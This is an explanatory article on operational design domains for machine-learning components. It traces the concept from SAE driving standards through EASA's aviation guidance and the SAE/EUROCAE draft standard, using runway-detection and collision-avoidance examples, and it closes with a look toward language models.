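# Operational design domains for machine-learning components, from aviation and road vehicles to language models

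## What is an operational design domain, and why would a learned component need its own?

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from driving automation, where an ODD might cover only motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at speeds below 60 km/h. Aviation engineers have since adopted it for components that contain a machine-learning model. They write an ODD for that component alone and tie it to the data they use to train, test and monitor the model.

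### The concept in driving automation

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), which engineers cite as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle and aerospace industries. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving system, or one feature of it, is specifically designed. These include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. The first edition, published in January 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead, which SAE dropped as imprecise because it left out many relevant conditions. The definition has been stable since 2018, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats its wording.

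In practice, an ODD is a list of world attributes, which are properties of the surroundings that a person can name and check, with the permitted values for each. One of SAE's examples is a feature for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a driverless vehicle for a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions must hold at once. If rain starts on the freeway, the first feature is outside its domain, even though the road, traffic and markings haven't changed.

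The ODD is separate from the level of automation. SAE grades features from 0 to 5 by how they divide the driving between person and machine. Levels 1 to 4 have a limited domain, while a level 5 feature would work wherever a human could drive. The level alone shows little about how hard a feature is to build. Driverless airport shuttles have counted as level 4 for decades because they run on a fixed, enclosed course with almost no hazards. A level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

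The consequences of leaving the domain also depend on the level of automation. A level 3 feature prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A level 4 feature has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition on its own, for example by parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

### What a safety case does with a domain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The ODD defines that environment. The top claim might be that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk inside its domain. Developers break this into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a track test, a simulation or a fault analysis.

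Guidance from the University of York says that once developers have fixed the conditions, they must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, by handing control to a driver or by other means. If the evidence falls short, the developers may have to restrict the conditions further. For instance, removing night driving from the domain removes the need for evidence about safe driving at night. Restricting the domain in this way is legitimate and probably the most useful thing about an ODD, but the vehicle will often leave a very narrow domain, and it has to reach a safe state each time.

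Regulators now work this way too. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The draft set no numerical performance thresholds, so it relied almost entirely on the manufacturer's safety argument and the domain that limits its scope.

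Every item in that description is a fact about the world outside the vehicle. Such facts only partly determine whether a component that learned its task from examples will work.

### A camera that finds the runway

A camera system could help an aircraft land by working out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in an image. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) explains that such a system is meant for a future with one pilot on board, who may not be able to handle every task in the last minutes of a flight. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design. A model draws a box around the runway, another step finds the runway's corners and edges inside the box, and a final calculation, which needs no machine learning, turns those points into a position. The paper's public image set and trained models cover the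 first stage, drawing the box.

They also wrote an ODD for it, in which the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the runway threshold, where the landing surface begins. It is within 3 degrees of the centreline, on a descent path of between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. It may bank by up to 30 degrees at the far end of the approach but only 10 degrees at the near end. The weather is good, and the runway has the "piano", the row of stripes painted across its threshold.

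Bougacha and colleagues kept the weather limit partly because some of their image sources, which lay satellite photographs over a terrain model, cannot produce night scenes or bad weather. The available data therefore helped shape the domain, the reverse of what one would expect.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Developers train the detector on images in which each runway is already marked with the correct box. An optimisation procedure compares the model's boxes with the correct ones and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the difference. The developers hold back other images as validation data, which they use to compare versions of the model and to choose settings, such as the minimum score that counts as a detection. Because these choices fit the model slightly to the validation data, a fair estimate of the error needs test data that influenced neither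 the training nor the choices.

Bougacha and colleagues produced about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, with up to 30 images of each runway from each image source. To keep the test data separate from the training data, they used half the airports for training and the other half for testing. If they had split the images at random instead, almost every runway in the test data would also have appeared in training, and a model that had memorised particular airports would have scored well.

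With conventional aviation software, engineers write requirements, programmers turn them into code, and testers check the code against the requirements. In machine learning, statistical algorithms instead infer the intended behaviour from data, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). When a component learns to recognise runways, for example, no one writes down what a runway looks like, so the data take over the role of the specification.

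*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, points out that a specification by data is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that for an input between two training examples, the model's response will lie between the two correct answers. Nothing in training guarantees this. The examples can also teach the wrong rule. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A runway detector could similarly come to rely on the painted stripes or the strip of mown grass alongside, and its developers might not notice if all their test images share the feature.

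### Which inputs, and how often

A model's measured error rate depends on the input distribution, which is how likely different inputs are to reach the model. An ordinary ODD specifies which conditions may occur, but usually not how often.

The difference can be large. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the runway detector fails on 0.1% of images from the middle of the permitted approach cone and on 5% of images from its outer edge. Its overall error rate is

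$$R = \sum_i p_i\, e_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs of kind $i$ and $e_i$ is the error rate on that kind. If 40% of the test images come from the edge, the test gives 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2.1%. If airliners in ordinary service spend only 2% of their approaches near the edge, the rate in operation is about 0.2%. On a gusty day, with 30% near the edge, it is about 1.6%. The model is the same throughout, and every image is inside the ODD.

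Here the test underestimated performance in ordinary service, but it would have overestimated it if the weak spot had been in a region the test images rarely covered. For the runway data, Bougacha and colleagues drew positions evenly across the permitted ranges, although their software can also concentrate them around a typical approach or use recorded flight paths.

Statistical claims about a model usually rest on the further assumption that test inputs and operational inputs are independent draws from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Successive frames from one landing are not independent, since a detector that misses the runway in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The images in a data set are not independent either, for the same reason. For estimating how well the detector will do at a new airport, the effective sample size of the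 LARD 2.0 test data is closer to 130, the number of airports, than to the tens of thousands of images.

The assurance lapses when the input distribution changes. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich stresses that learning theory offers guarantees only for inputs from the training distribution (generalisation bounds, which a later section examines). If operation concentrates on a region that the training data covered badly, the error can be arbitrarily large. Dietterich's slides give an example from work on a runway detector by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues. When they drew situations at random from a model of normal operation, 0.6% fell in regions where the detector fails. When they used a procedure that searched for such regions, 57.2% did. Both figures are valid, but the first describes normal operation and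 is reassuring only as long as nobody, and nothing in the environment, is steering the inputs towards the regions where the detector fails.

### Conditions, images and the reach of the model

It helps to distinguish the conditions in the world, the images that reach the model, and the region where the model has learned to work. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who also use runway detection as their example, adopt the term "model scope" for that region, meaning the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. They note that a model can succeed on inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble that data.

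A traditional ODD can easily specify fog, because a person can name it and a weather report can record it. But if the domain allowed light fog and the training images were satellite photographs without any, an aircraft in light fog would be inside its domain while its detector received an image unlike any in training. Conversely, the good-weather domain can forbid a landing on which the detector would work well, because thin fog that hides a runway six kilometres away may barely alter an image taken from 300 metres.

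An ODD that describes only the surroundings cannot rule out a blurred image. The day may be clear, the aircraft on the centreline and the stripes fresh, so that every attribute on the list has a permitted value, but moisture or a loose mount can still put the camera out of focus. The ODD therefore also needs a parameter that describes the image, and Kaakai and colleagues include blur, brightness and contrast among the things that an aviation ODD may have to specify. Only tests on the particular model can show how much blur matters.

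An unusual runway marking is the most awkward of these cases. If the domain does not mention the piano stripes, an approach to a runway with different paint can still meet every listed condition. The image is sharp and bright, and from several kilometres out it differs from the training images in only a few pixels, so a general measure of similarity might well pass it. If the detector learned to rely on the stripes, it still fails. Bougacha and colleagues did mention the piano, and they needed to because even among the world's busiest airports they found smaller runways with other markings, which they removed. Including a few such runways in the training data would not necessarily have solved the problem since, as the National Academies note, learned models favour common cases and make more mistakes on rare ones.

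A learned component needs its own domain because of these mismatches. The aircraft's operating conditions still apply to it, but they leave out properties of the input that determine whether the model works. They also don't refer to the examples that stand in for the model's specification. A component-level ODD can add the missing parameters, and engineers can then use it to check whether the training images cover the domain and whether the test images occur in realistic proportions.

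Engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, so, as Dario and colleagues themselves acknowledge, a method that begins by specifying them may require information that engineers lack. The objection has some force, but saying where a detector should work is much easier than saying how to recognise a runway, and the LARD 2.0 domain fits on a page. The written list may still omit a parameter that matters, and collecting more data to match the list will not reveal the omission.

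The discussion so far concerns a camera, whose inputs come from a physical world with attributes such as altitude, weather and paint. A language model takes free text, which has no obvious list of attributes to check. Its users choose the inputs, and some of them behave like the search procedure in Dietterich's example. What changes when engineers tie a domain to data, and would that help with a language model?

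## How does Europe's aviation regulator define the domain of a machine-learning component?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in Europe. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, a preview of the guidance it expects to apply to machine learning. The core of the paper is a set of objectives, each with a code such as DA-03. For many objectives, EASA suggests how an applicant (usually a manufacturer) could show compliance. The paper is not law, but applicants can use it to prepare for certification and EASA can refer to it in individual projects.

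EASA's Issue 01 dealt only with systems that assist a person, which the agency calls Level 1. Issue 02 added Level 2, where the system may also choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. Issue 02 covers only models that developers freeze before approval, not ones that keep learning in service. At first, EASA will also accept no learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. That probably excludes, for now, a runway detector that a landing depends on.

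### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aviation's usual method is development assurance. Engineers divide the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems, and then for individual pieces of hardware and software. They then work back up, testing each piece against the requirement it came from. A diagram of the process forms a V. Engineers can't trace requirements all the way down into a trained model, because no requirement corresponds to any one of its internal numbers.

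EASA therefore adds what it calls learning assurance. This means all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (work on new inputs) and be robust (keep working in all foreseeable conditions).

The W-shaped process puts these actions in order. On the first downstroke, developers write the component's requirements, collect and prepare data, and train a model, which they verify on the upstroke. On the second downstroke, they convert the model into a form that runs on aircraft hardware. The conversion can change the model's behaviour, for example if the hardware stores numbers less precisely, so developers verify the converted model too, then return to the requirements at the top of the W. They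 may repeat parts of the W several times, since poor training results may require them to collect more data or change the domain. The system's conventional parts follow an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel.

The W process applies to the ML constituent, which EASA calls the "AI/ML constituent". It contains at least one piece of hardware or software with a trained model inside, and the conventional processing before and after it. For the runway detector, that would include the code that prepares the camera image and the model that draws the box. EASA introduced the constituent as a level between the whole system and its individual items. It gave the constituent its own domain because a description of the system's operating conditions is usually not detailed enough to guide the choice of data.

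### From the system's domain to the constituent's

Under objective CO-04, an applicant first writes a concept of operations for the whole system. This document sets out who the users are, how they and the system divide the tasks, and how the work proceeds step by step, including when the system performs badly. It also defines the operational domain (OD), the operating conditions of the whole system, such as geography and weather. The OD is close to what the driving standards call an ODD. EASA considers the way aircraft makers have always recorded operating conditions too informal for systems that contain machine learning.

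Under Objective DA-03, the applicant then defines the parameters of the constituent's ODD and traces each one to the corresponding parameter of the system's OD, if there is one.

Usually the constituent's range is the same as the system's or narrower. Suppose an aircraft's landing system has to work in light haze, but the runway detector performs well enough only in clear air. The developers can restrict the detector's ODD to clear air and leave the system's OD as it is, as long as another part of the landing system, such as a radio landing aid, does the detector's job in haze.

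In exceptional cases, EASA allows a range to be wider than the system's if this improves the model's performance. For example, if the system permits descent paths between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, developers might train the detector on paths from 1.5 to 5.5 degrees. An approach at 5.2 degrees would then no longer be at the edge of the training data, where learned models tend to be less reliable.

Ranges may also depend on one another. The domain that Bougacha and colleagues wrote for their runway images has this feature, since the aircraft may bank by 30 degrees when it is 6,000 metres out but only by 10 degrees at 280 metres. If the limit falls evenly in between (an assumption made here for simplicity), the permitted bank angle $\phi$, in degrees, at a distance of $d$ metres is

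$$|\phi| \le 10 + 20 \cdot \frac{d - 280}{5720}.$$

At 1,000 metres this gives a bank limit of about 12.5 degrees, so a bank of 20 degrees at that distance is outside the domain. A list of independent ranges would admit this combination, because each value is within the overall range for its parameter. A third of all the combinations that such a list admits would be outside the domain. Developers who ignored the dependency would spend effort collecting images of approaches that no airliner should fly, and a monitor that checked each parameter separately would not detect these approaches if they occurred.

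EASA expects the ODD to change during training, and suggests that developers could stop revising it once the model or the constituent reaches its required performance. But if developers remove a region from the domain because the model did badly there on the test data, the error rate they then report for the rest of the domain will tend to be too low.

### Sensors and images

Some parameters of the constituent ODD have no counterpart in the OD. EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration for a camera, and sensitivity and directionality for a microphone. An image taken on a clear day can therefore fall outside the constituent ODD because it is blurred. Developers might measure blur as the number of pixels over which a sharp edge spreads. If experiments showed that the detector starts to miss runways above three pixels, they could set the limit there.

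A limit like this comes from the model, and the aircraft's designers may not know about it. EASA treats it as a derived requirement, one that may not follow from any higher-level requirement. Under objectives DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant passes such requirements back to the engineers and safety assessors responsible for the system and works out their effects. For example, the blur limit could lead them to ask for a stiffer camera mount.

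The content of an image is harder to specify than its quality. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is three million numbers, each typically between 0 and 255. Allowing the full range for every number would admit every possible picture, including random noise, and no narrower set of ranges would pick out the pictures that show a runway. EASA notes that some parameters, especially in computer vision, will need a "semantic approach", in which developers define the domain by what the picture shows, such as the weather or the time of year.

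EASA says little about how to do this, and the semantic approach uses terms that can be hard to apply to images. Software can compute an image's brightness exactly, but deciding whether the image shows light haze takes judgement. Two people labelling the same images may disagree, and the visibility the airport reports may differ from the visibility along the approach. Developers therefore need a working definition of each such term, even if it seems clear in the ODD, before they can count how many of their images qualify.

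### Requirements on the data

After defining the parameters, the applicant writes requirements for the data it will use in training, testing and verification (objective DA-04). These requirements cover where the data came from, how accurate and detailed the data are, who or what labelled them, and how the applicant protects them from corruption. They also cover the independence of the training, validation and test sets, though EASA may relax the independence requirement for less critical uses.

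These requirements apply to each parameter of the ODD separately. If distance to the runway is a parameter, the applicant has to decide how accurately it needs to know the distance at which each image was taken. An error of 100 metres matters little in the middle of the approach, but it can put an image on the wrong side of the 280-metre limit.

The data must also be complete and representative. Here, "complete" means that the data leave no relevant part of the domain empty, and "representative" means that they have the same proportions as in operation (a later section covers the tests for both). Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) read EASA's guidance as requiring proof that the domain has no critical gaps (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*).

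Under Objective DM-01, the applicant must identify sources and collect data in accordance with the ODD and these requirements. Where the data fall short, EASA allows developers to alter existing images, for example by rotating or cropping them, or to add synthetic ones. How much this helps depends on the parameter. Rotating a runway image approximates the view from a banking aircraft reasonably well, but darkening a daytime image does not reproduce the view at night, when a pilot sees mainly the runway lights. Darkened images would make the dataset appear to cover night conditions without adding examples of what a pilot sees in them.

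### Expert review and monitoring

EASA calls a correct and complete definition of the operational design domain (ODD) a prerequisite for data of adequate quality. Under objective DA-07, experts in developing the machine-learning constituent and integrating it into the system review the ODD's parameters, their ranges, the dependencies between them, and the terms that developers defined semantically. They also check that the ODD is consistent with what the constituent is supposed to do.

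A review like this should catch a wrong limit or a missing dependency, but it is less likely to catch a missing parameter, especially one like the painted stripes, which may matter to the model but seem irrelevant to a pilot. EASA mentions that developers should detect and manage "novelties" as they refine the domain. The aviation standards committee has developed this idea much further, as described in the next section.

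The remaining defence is to watch the system in operation. Objective DA-02, which governs the constituent's requirements in general, calls for several kinds of monitoring:

- ODD monitoring checks whether the listed parameters are within their ranges.
- Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the data on which developers built the model.
- Performance monitoring checks how well the constituent is doing its job.

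The applicant also has to specify what data the system will record. Because monitoring is required from the start, developers have to consider early whether they can measure a parameter in flight. The aircraft measures its bank angle, and software can compute the blur of an image, but detecting "light haze" would require another instrument or a second model, and that model would have its own domain.

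### How far a distribution defines the domain

The constituent ODD in Issue 02 is a list of parameters with permitted ranges. It is more detailed than the list for a driving feature, includes parameters for the sensor, and may contain dependencies, but someone could write it without stating how often anything occurs. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that aviation defines a domain by a distribution of data while the driving standards define it by conditions in the world.

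The requirements on data introduce distributions. Representativeness depends on a data set's proportions, so to show it the applicant needs some account of the proportions in operation. EASA's objective on generalisation, LM-04, concerns bounds that also assume a distribution (a later section examines what they guarantee). The main difference from the driving standards is therefore what developers have to do with the list. In aviation, it determines which data they collect, the standard they judge the data by, and what the constituent monitors in service.

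Two applicants could write identical constituent ODDs for the same runway detector and still report very different error rates if their test images covered the operating conditions in different proportions. Only the data requirements, and the evidence behind them, show which rate applies to a given aircraft.

### A collision-avoidance example

EASA sets objectives but does not specify most of the method, and for DA-03 it defers to industry standards that were still in preparation. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose their own method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They tried it on pyCASX, a system related to the ACAS X family of airborne collision-avoidance systems.

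ACAS X advises pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a precomputed table that is too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware. A neural network can reproduce the table in much less memory, but it gets some entries wrong. Engineers have therefore proposed combining the network with a "Safety Net" that ensures the advice stays correct while still saving memory. One way to do this is to store the original entries wherever the network gets them wrong.

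Werner and colleagues begin with the concept of operations and write the OD as a table. They then break the system down into functions and identify those that a learned model will perform. From these results they derive a second table, the constituent ODD, which they use to help choose the network's inputs. This table goes beyond EASA's own list because it has to contain the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, had based the table format on ISO 34503, an international standard for describing the ODD of an automated road vehicle.

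A simplified example shows how to get from one table to the other. It covers only advice to climb or descend, and the choice of rows and the limits are invented for illustration.

| Condition for the whole system | Parameter of the network's domain | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Own aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute | Own vertical speed, −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | Copied the range |
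| Other aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute | Other aircraft's vertical speed, −6,000 to 6,000 feet per minute | Widened the range |
| Other aircraft is within 10 nautical miles | Time until the two aircraft meet horizontally, 0 to 40 seconds | Combined distance with closing speed |
| None | Previous advice, from a fixed list | Added a parameter |

The third row needs the most care. Two jets closing at 900 knots cover 10 nautical miles in 40 seconds, so they enter the system's domain and the network's at the same time. Two aircraft closing at 180 knots would take 200 seconds. For the first 160 seconds they are inside the system's domain but outside the network's, and the conventional software has to detect this and wait. To fill in the distributions, the developers would also need records or a model of real encounters between aircraft.

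Werner and colleagues report that their method produced a more detailed ODD for pyCASX than others had written for the same use. The added detail helps in choosing data, but it doesn't show that the ODD includes everything that matters. They also say that their method addresses only some of EASA's objectives and isn't enough for a complete assurance case.

Collision avoidance is also a favourable case because the network has only a few numerical inputs, each with an obvious physical meaning, and the original table gives the correct answer for every entry. Developers can compare the network with the whole table, so they don't need a representative sample for that comparison. A runway detector has neither advantage, so its safety argument depends much more on its ODD.

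### Where the rules stand

EASA has already applied its early concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, according to its *AI Roadmap 2.0*. A special condition is a requirement that a regulator writes for a particular design when the general rules don't cover it.

EASA published a proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to individual domains of aviation.

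EASA's first proposal keeps the link between domain and data. Organisations will have to define the operational domain of each AI system and ensure that their training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions in which it will operate, EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The proposal also covers how a system behaves on data from outside that domain, and it does not permit learning during operation.

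On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also explores Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user remote or absent.

A blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), indicates that the two-level structure remains, with an OD for the system and a finer-grained ODD below it. The lower level is now called simply an "AI constituent", since it need not contain machine learning. EASA also calls the pair of domains a "proxy" for traceability, because engineers can't trace an output of the model to a requirement but can establish that it occurred under the conditions they declared. "Proxy" is a fair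 description, since an output can occur inside the declared domain and still be wrong.

### EASA on language models

In Issue 02, EASA classed generative AI based on large language models as "hybrid AI", which combines approaches such as machine learning and symbolic reasoning. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency, does the same. The classification is a little odd, since developers produce a language model by machine learning alone. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, including deep learning, and leaves the rest, including language models, for later issues. NPA 2025-07 also leaves language models for later. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that generative and hybrid AI will follow.

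According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed Issue 03 goes further by explicitly including large language models, but only within "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific jobs in defined contexts. EASA believes no one can at present certify general-purpose AI of human breadth. The proposal also allows some use of off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be and careful evaluation of their performance.

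The method is harder to apply to off-the-shelf models. An airline supplier that buys access to a language model did not collect the training data and usually cannot inspect them, so it can't show that anyone chose them to fit its domain. It can still choose its own test data, so presumably most of the evidence would have to come from tests on the declared job. The strict limits on criticality make sense as a way to compensate for the missing evidence about training data.

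In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants, among other things, where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how they will detect misuse after deployment. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale's article that an AI system at the limits of its ODD may stop answering or invent an answer without alerting the user.

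Issue 02 contains two remarks that bear on spoken input. EASA asks developers to consider users' accents when they judge whether data are representative, and it lists microphone properties among the possible parameters of an ODD. Both concern how words sound when they reach the model. An ODD for a language model would also have to limit the content of requests, and Issue 02 has no parameter for that.

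## How does the aviation standards committee sort data inside and outside the domain?

The most important industry standard that EASA defers to is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European organisation for civil aviation equipment, are writing it together. Their joint committee dates from 2019 and has members from industry, universities and the aviation authorities. SAE calls the committee G-34 and the draft ARP6983, while EUROCAE calls the committee WG-114 and the draft ED-324.

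Kaakai and colleagues explained the committee's approach to domains in their 2023 paper, which they described as one of the cornerstones of the future standard. They sort the data a learned component could receive into six categories. One category, novelty data, covers inputs that the written domain includes by mistake, and a running system may be unable to detect them.

### A standard for both sides of the Atlantic

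American and European authorities recognise each other's approvals largely because they rely on the same jointly written standards. The standard for conventional software is DO-178C, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it isn't enough for a trained model. Under DO-178C, engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have exercised. This measure is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

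The new standard uses the same W-shaped process and ML constituent as EASA's guidance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, the first issue covers only supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than assurance level C, just below the two levels that EASA excludes for now. It also leaves out information security. EUROCAE plans a separate report on that subject, which would presumably cover deliberate attacks on a component's inputs.

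The standard is behind schedule. In mid-2025, EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page listed the end of that year as the target. By August, the committee had about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot to work through and was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December, and it had apparently not appeared by early December. Supporting reports on reinforcement learning and example uses are due in mid-2027.

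EASA worries mainly that the standard will come too late for its own rulemaking, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the standard emphasises how developers build a model more than how they evaluate the finished one. The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins began by submitting a description of the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results.

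### From the aircraft down to the model

Kaakai and colleagues call their approach "data-centric" and contrast it with the scenario-based approach for road vehicles, in which engineers describe situations such as a car cutting in on a wet motorway at night. Kaakai and colleagues instead start from the individual data points a component could receive and sort them by where they lie relative to its domain.

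The committee still writes the domain as a list of parameters with permitted ranges, adding distributions "when relevant". Its approach is data-centric mostly in how it uses the list afterwards. The committee also argues that aviation can't simply adopt the automotive guidance, because aviation regulators work differently, demand stricter evidence and expect new standards to fit the existing ones. These are good reasons for aviation to have its own standard, but they don't show that scenarios are a worse way to describe a domain.

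The parameters fall into three groups. Environmental parameters cover weather and image quality, and operational parameters cover altitude, speed and the aircraft's angles. System health parameters cover whether the component has to keep working when something else, such as a sensor or a control surface, has failed. This third group has no obvious equivalent in the lists described so far.

Engineers then allocate parts of the system's operational domain (OD) as they do requirements, first to each subsystem that uses machine learning (ML) and then to the ML constituent inside it. EASA's Issue 02 stops at the constituent, but Kaakai and colleagues also give each trained model its own ODD.

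The extra level is useful because a constituent also contains conventional code, which can handle inputs that the model cannot. The model's domain is therefore often smaller than the constituent's.

### Six categories of data

Every category is relative to a particular domain, so the same data point can belong to one category for the model and another for the constituent. The definitions are as follows:

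- **Nominal data** lie in the interior of the domain and are correct with respect to the component's requirements.
- **Edge cases** lie on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its minimum or maximum permitted value.
- **Corner cases** have two or more parameters at their limits. A feasible corner case is part of the component's job and lies inside the domain. An infeasible one is outside it.
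- **Outliers** lie outside the domain. They include the infeasible corner cases.
- **Inliers** appear to lie inside the domain because of an error in handling the data, such as a confusion of units.
- **Novelty data** lie inside the domain as written, but would have been outside it had a missing parameter been on the list.

Kaakai and colleagues define a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. Their worked example requires two or more, which keeps the categories separate.

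Some of the names are misleading. An inlier is a faulty record that looks like a good one, although the name sounds harmless. "Edge case" here refers only to a position on the boundary, whereas engineers often use it for any rare and difficult situation. Edge cases in this sense can be common. For example, if a component works during takeoff and its minimum speed is zero, every takeoff begins with an edge case or a corner case.

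Nominal data need not be common or well tested. A point can be deep inside the permitted ranges and still be in a region where the developers had few examples. Kaakai and colleagues address this by sorting data a second way. Data are "in-sample" if developers used them while building the model, and "out-of-sample" if the model receives them only in operation. In their example, the test data count as in-sample, whereas in ordinary machine-learning usage they are out-of-sample.

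### The takeoff example

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should be able to fly. Kaakai and colleagues give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's true airspeed to the local speed of sound. In their example the full envelope is the system's OD, and an ML constituent works only during takeoff. Its domain is

$$0 \le \text{Mach} \le 0.4, \qquad -1{,}300 \text{ ft} \le \text{altitude} \le 15{,}000 \text{ ft}.$$

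The altitude range covers the world's airports, from an airfield beside the Dead Sea at about −1,240 feet to Daocheng Yading in China at about 14,470 feet. Kaakai and colleagues cut off one corner of the rectangle because an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would have to be standing on a runway at that height, and there are none. This leaves a five-sided region.

They also suppose that the developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level and so restrict the model to 0 feet and above. As with the weather limit on the runway images, the available data partly determine the domain. The restriction excludes a few desert airfields and also Amsterdam's main airport, which is 11 feet below sea level, so some other part of the constituent would have to handle takeoffs there.

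Finally, heavy aircraft such as freighters often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or a requirement is missing and someone will discover this in service. In the second case, the domain in which the constituent really operates extends to Mach 0.5. The category of a point then depends on which of the three domains is in question:

| Data point | Model | Constituent as specified | Constituent as operated |
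|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Corner case |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

When a written domain is too small, it excludes conditions the component should have been able to handle, such as a freighter's takeoff at Mach 0.45 from an ordinary airport. This takeoff counts as an outlier, which is inconvenient, but a monitor can detect it because 0.45 is above the written limit. If cargo flights keep triggering such alarms, the engineers will probably work out that the written domain is too small.

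An inlier is harder to detect because its incorrect values fall inside the domain. In the example, a record of an aircraft at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet should be well outside the takeoff domain, but a scaling error divides the altitude by ten. The record then shows 2,000 feet and looks like an ordinary takeoff. If it is in the training data, the model may learn to respond at 2,000 feet as it should at 20,000. If the error happens in flight, the model responds as if the aircraft were at 2,000 feet when it is actually at 20,000.

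### What each category requires

The committee sorts the data to decide what the model, the constituent and the subsystem must each do. For each combination, Kaakai and colleagues give examples of possible effects, the resulting requirements and candidate safeguards, but they do not claim that these lists are complete.

An input can be outside the model's domain but inside the constituent's, such as a takeoff from Amsterdam. The model must not receive it, but the constituent must still process it. Code that runs before the model could check the altitude and send the input to an alternative function, perhaps a conventional table of values. If the input is also outside the constituent's domain, the subsystem must keep it away from the constituent and use something else.

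For inputs inside the model's domain, the safeguard depends on how much the developers know. If testing has revealed particular inputs on which the model does badly, and these can recur exactly in operation, a monitor can detect them and substitute another value. For untested inputs, developers can expect only that the model will be weak in some regions. They can try to find those regions, watch for drift in the input distribution, and check that each output is within a plausible range.

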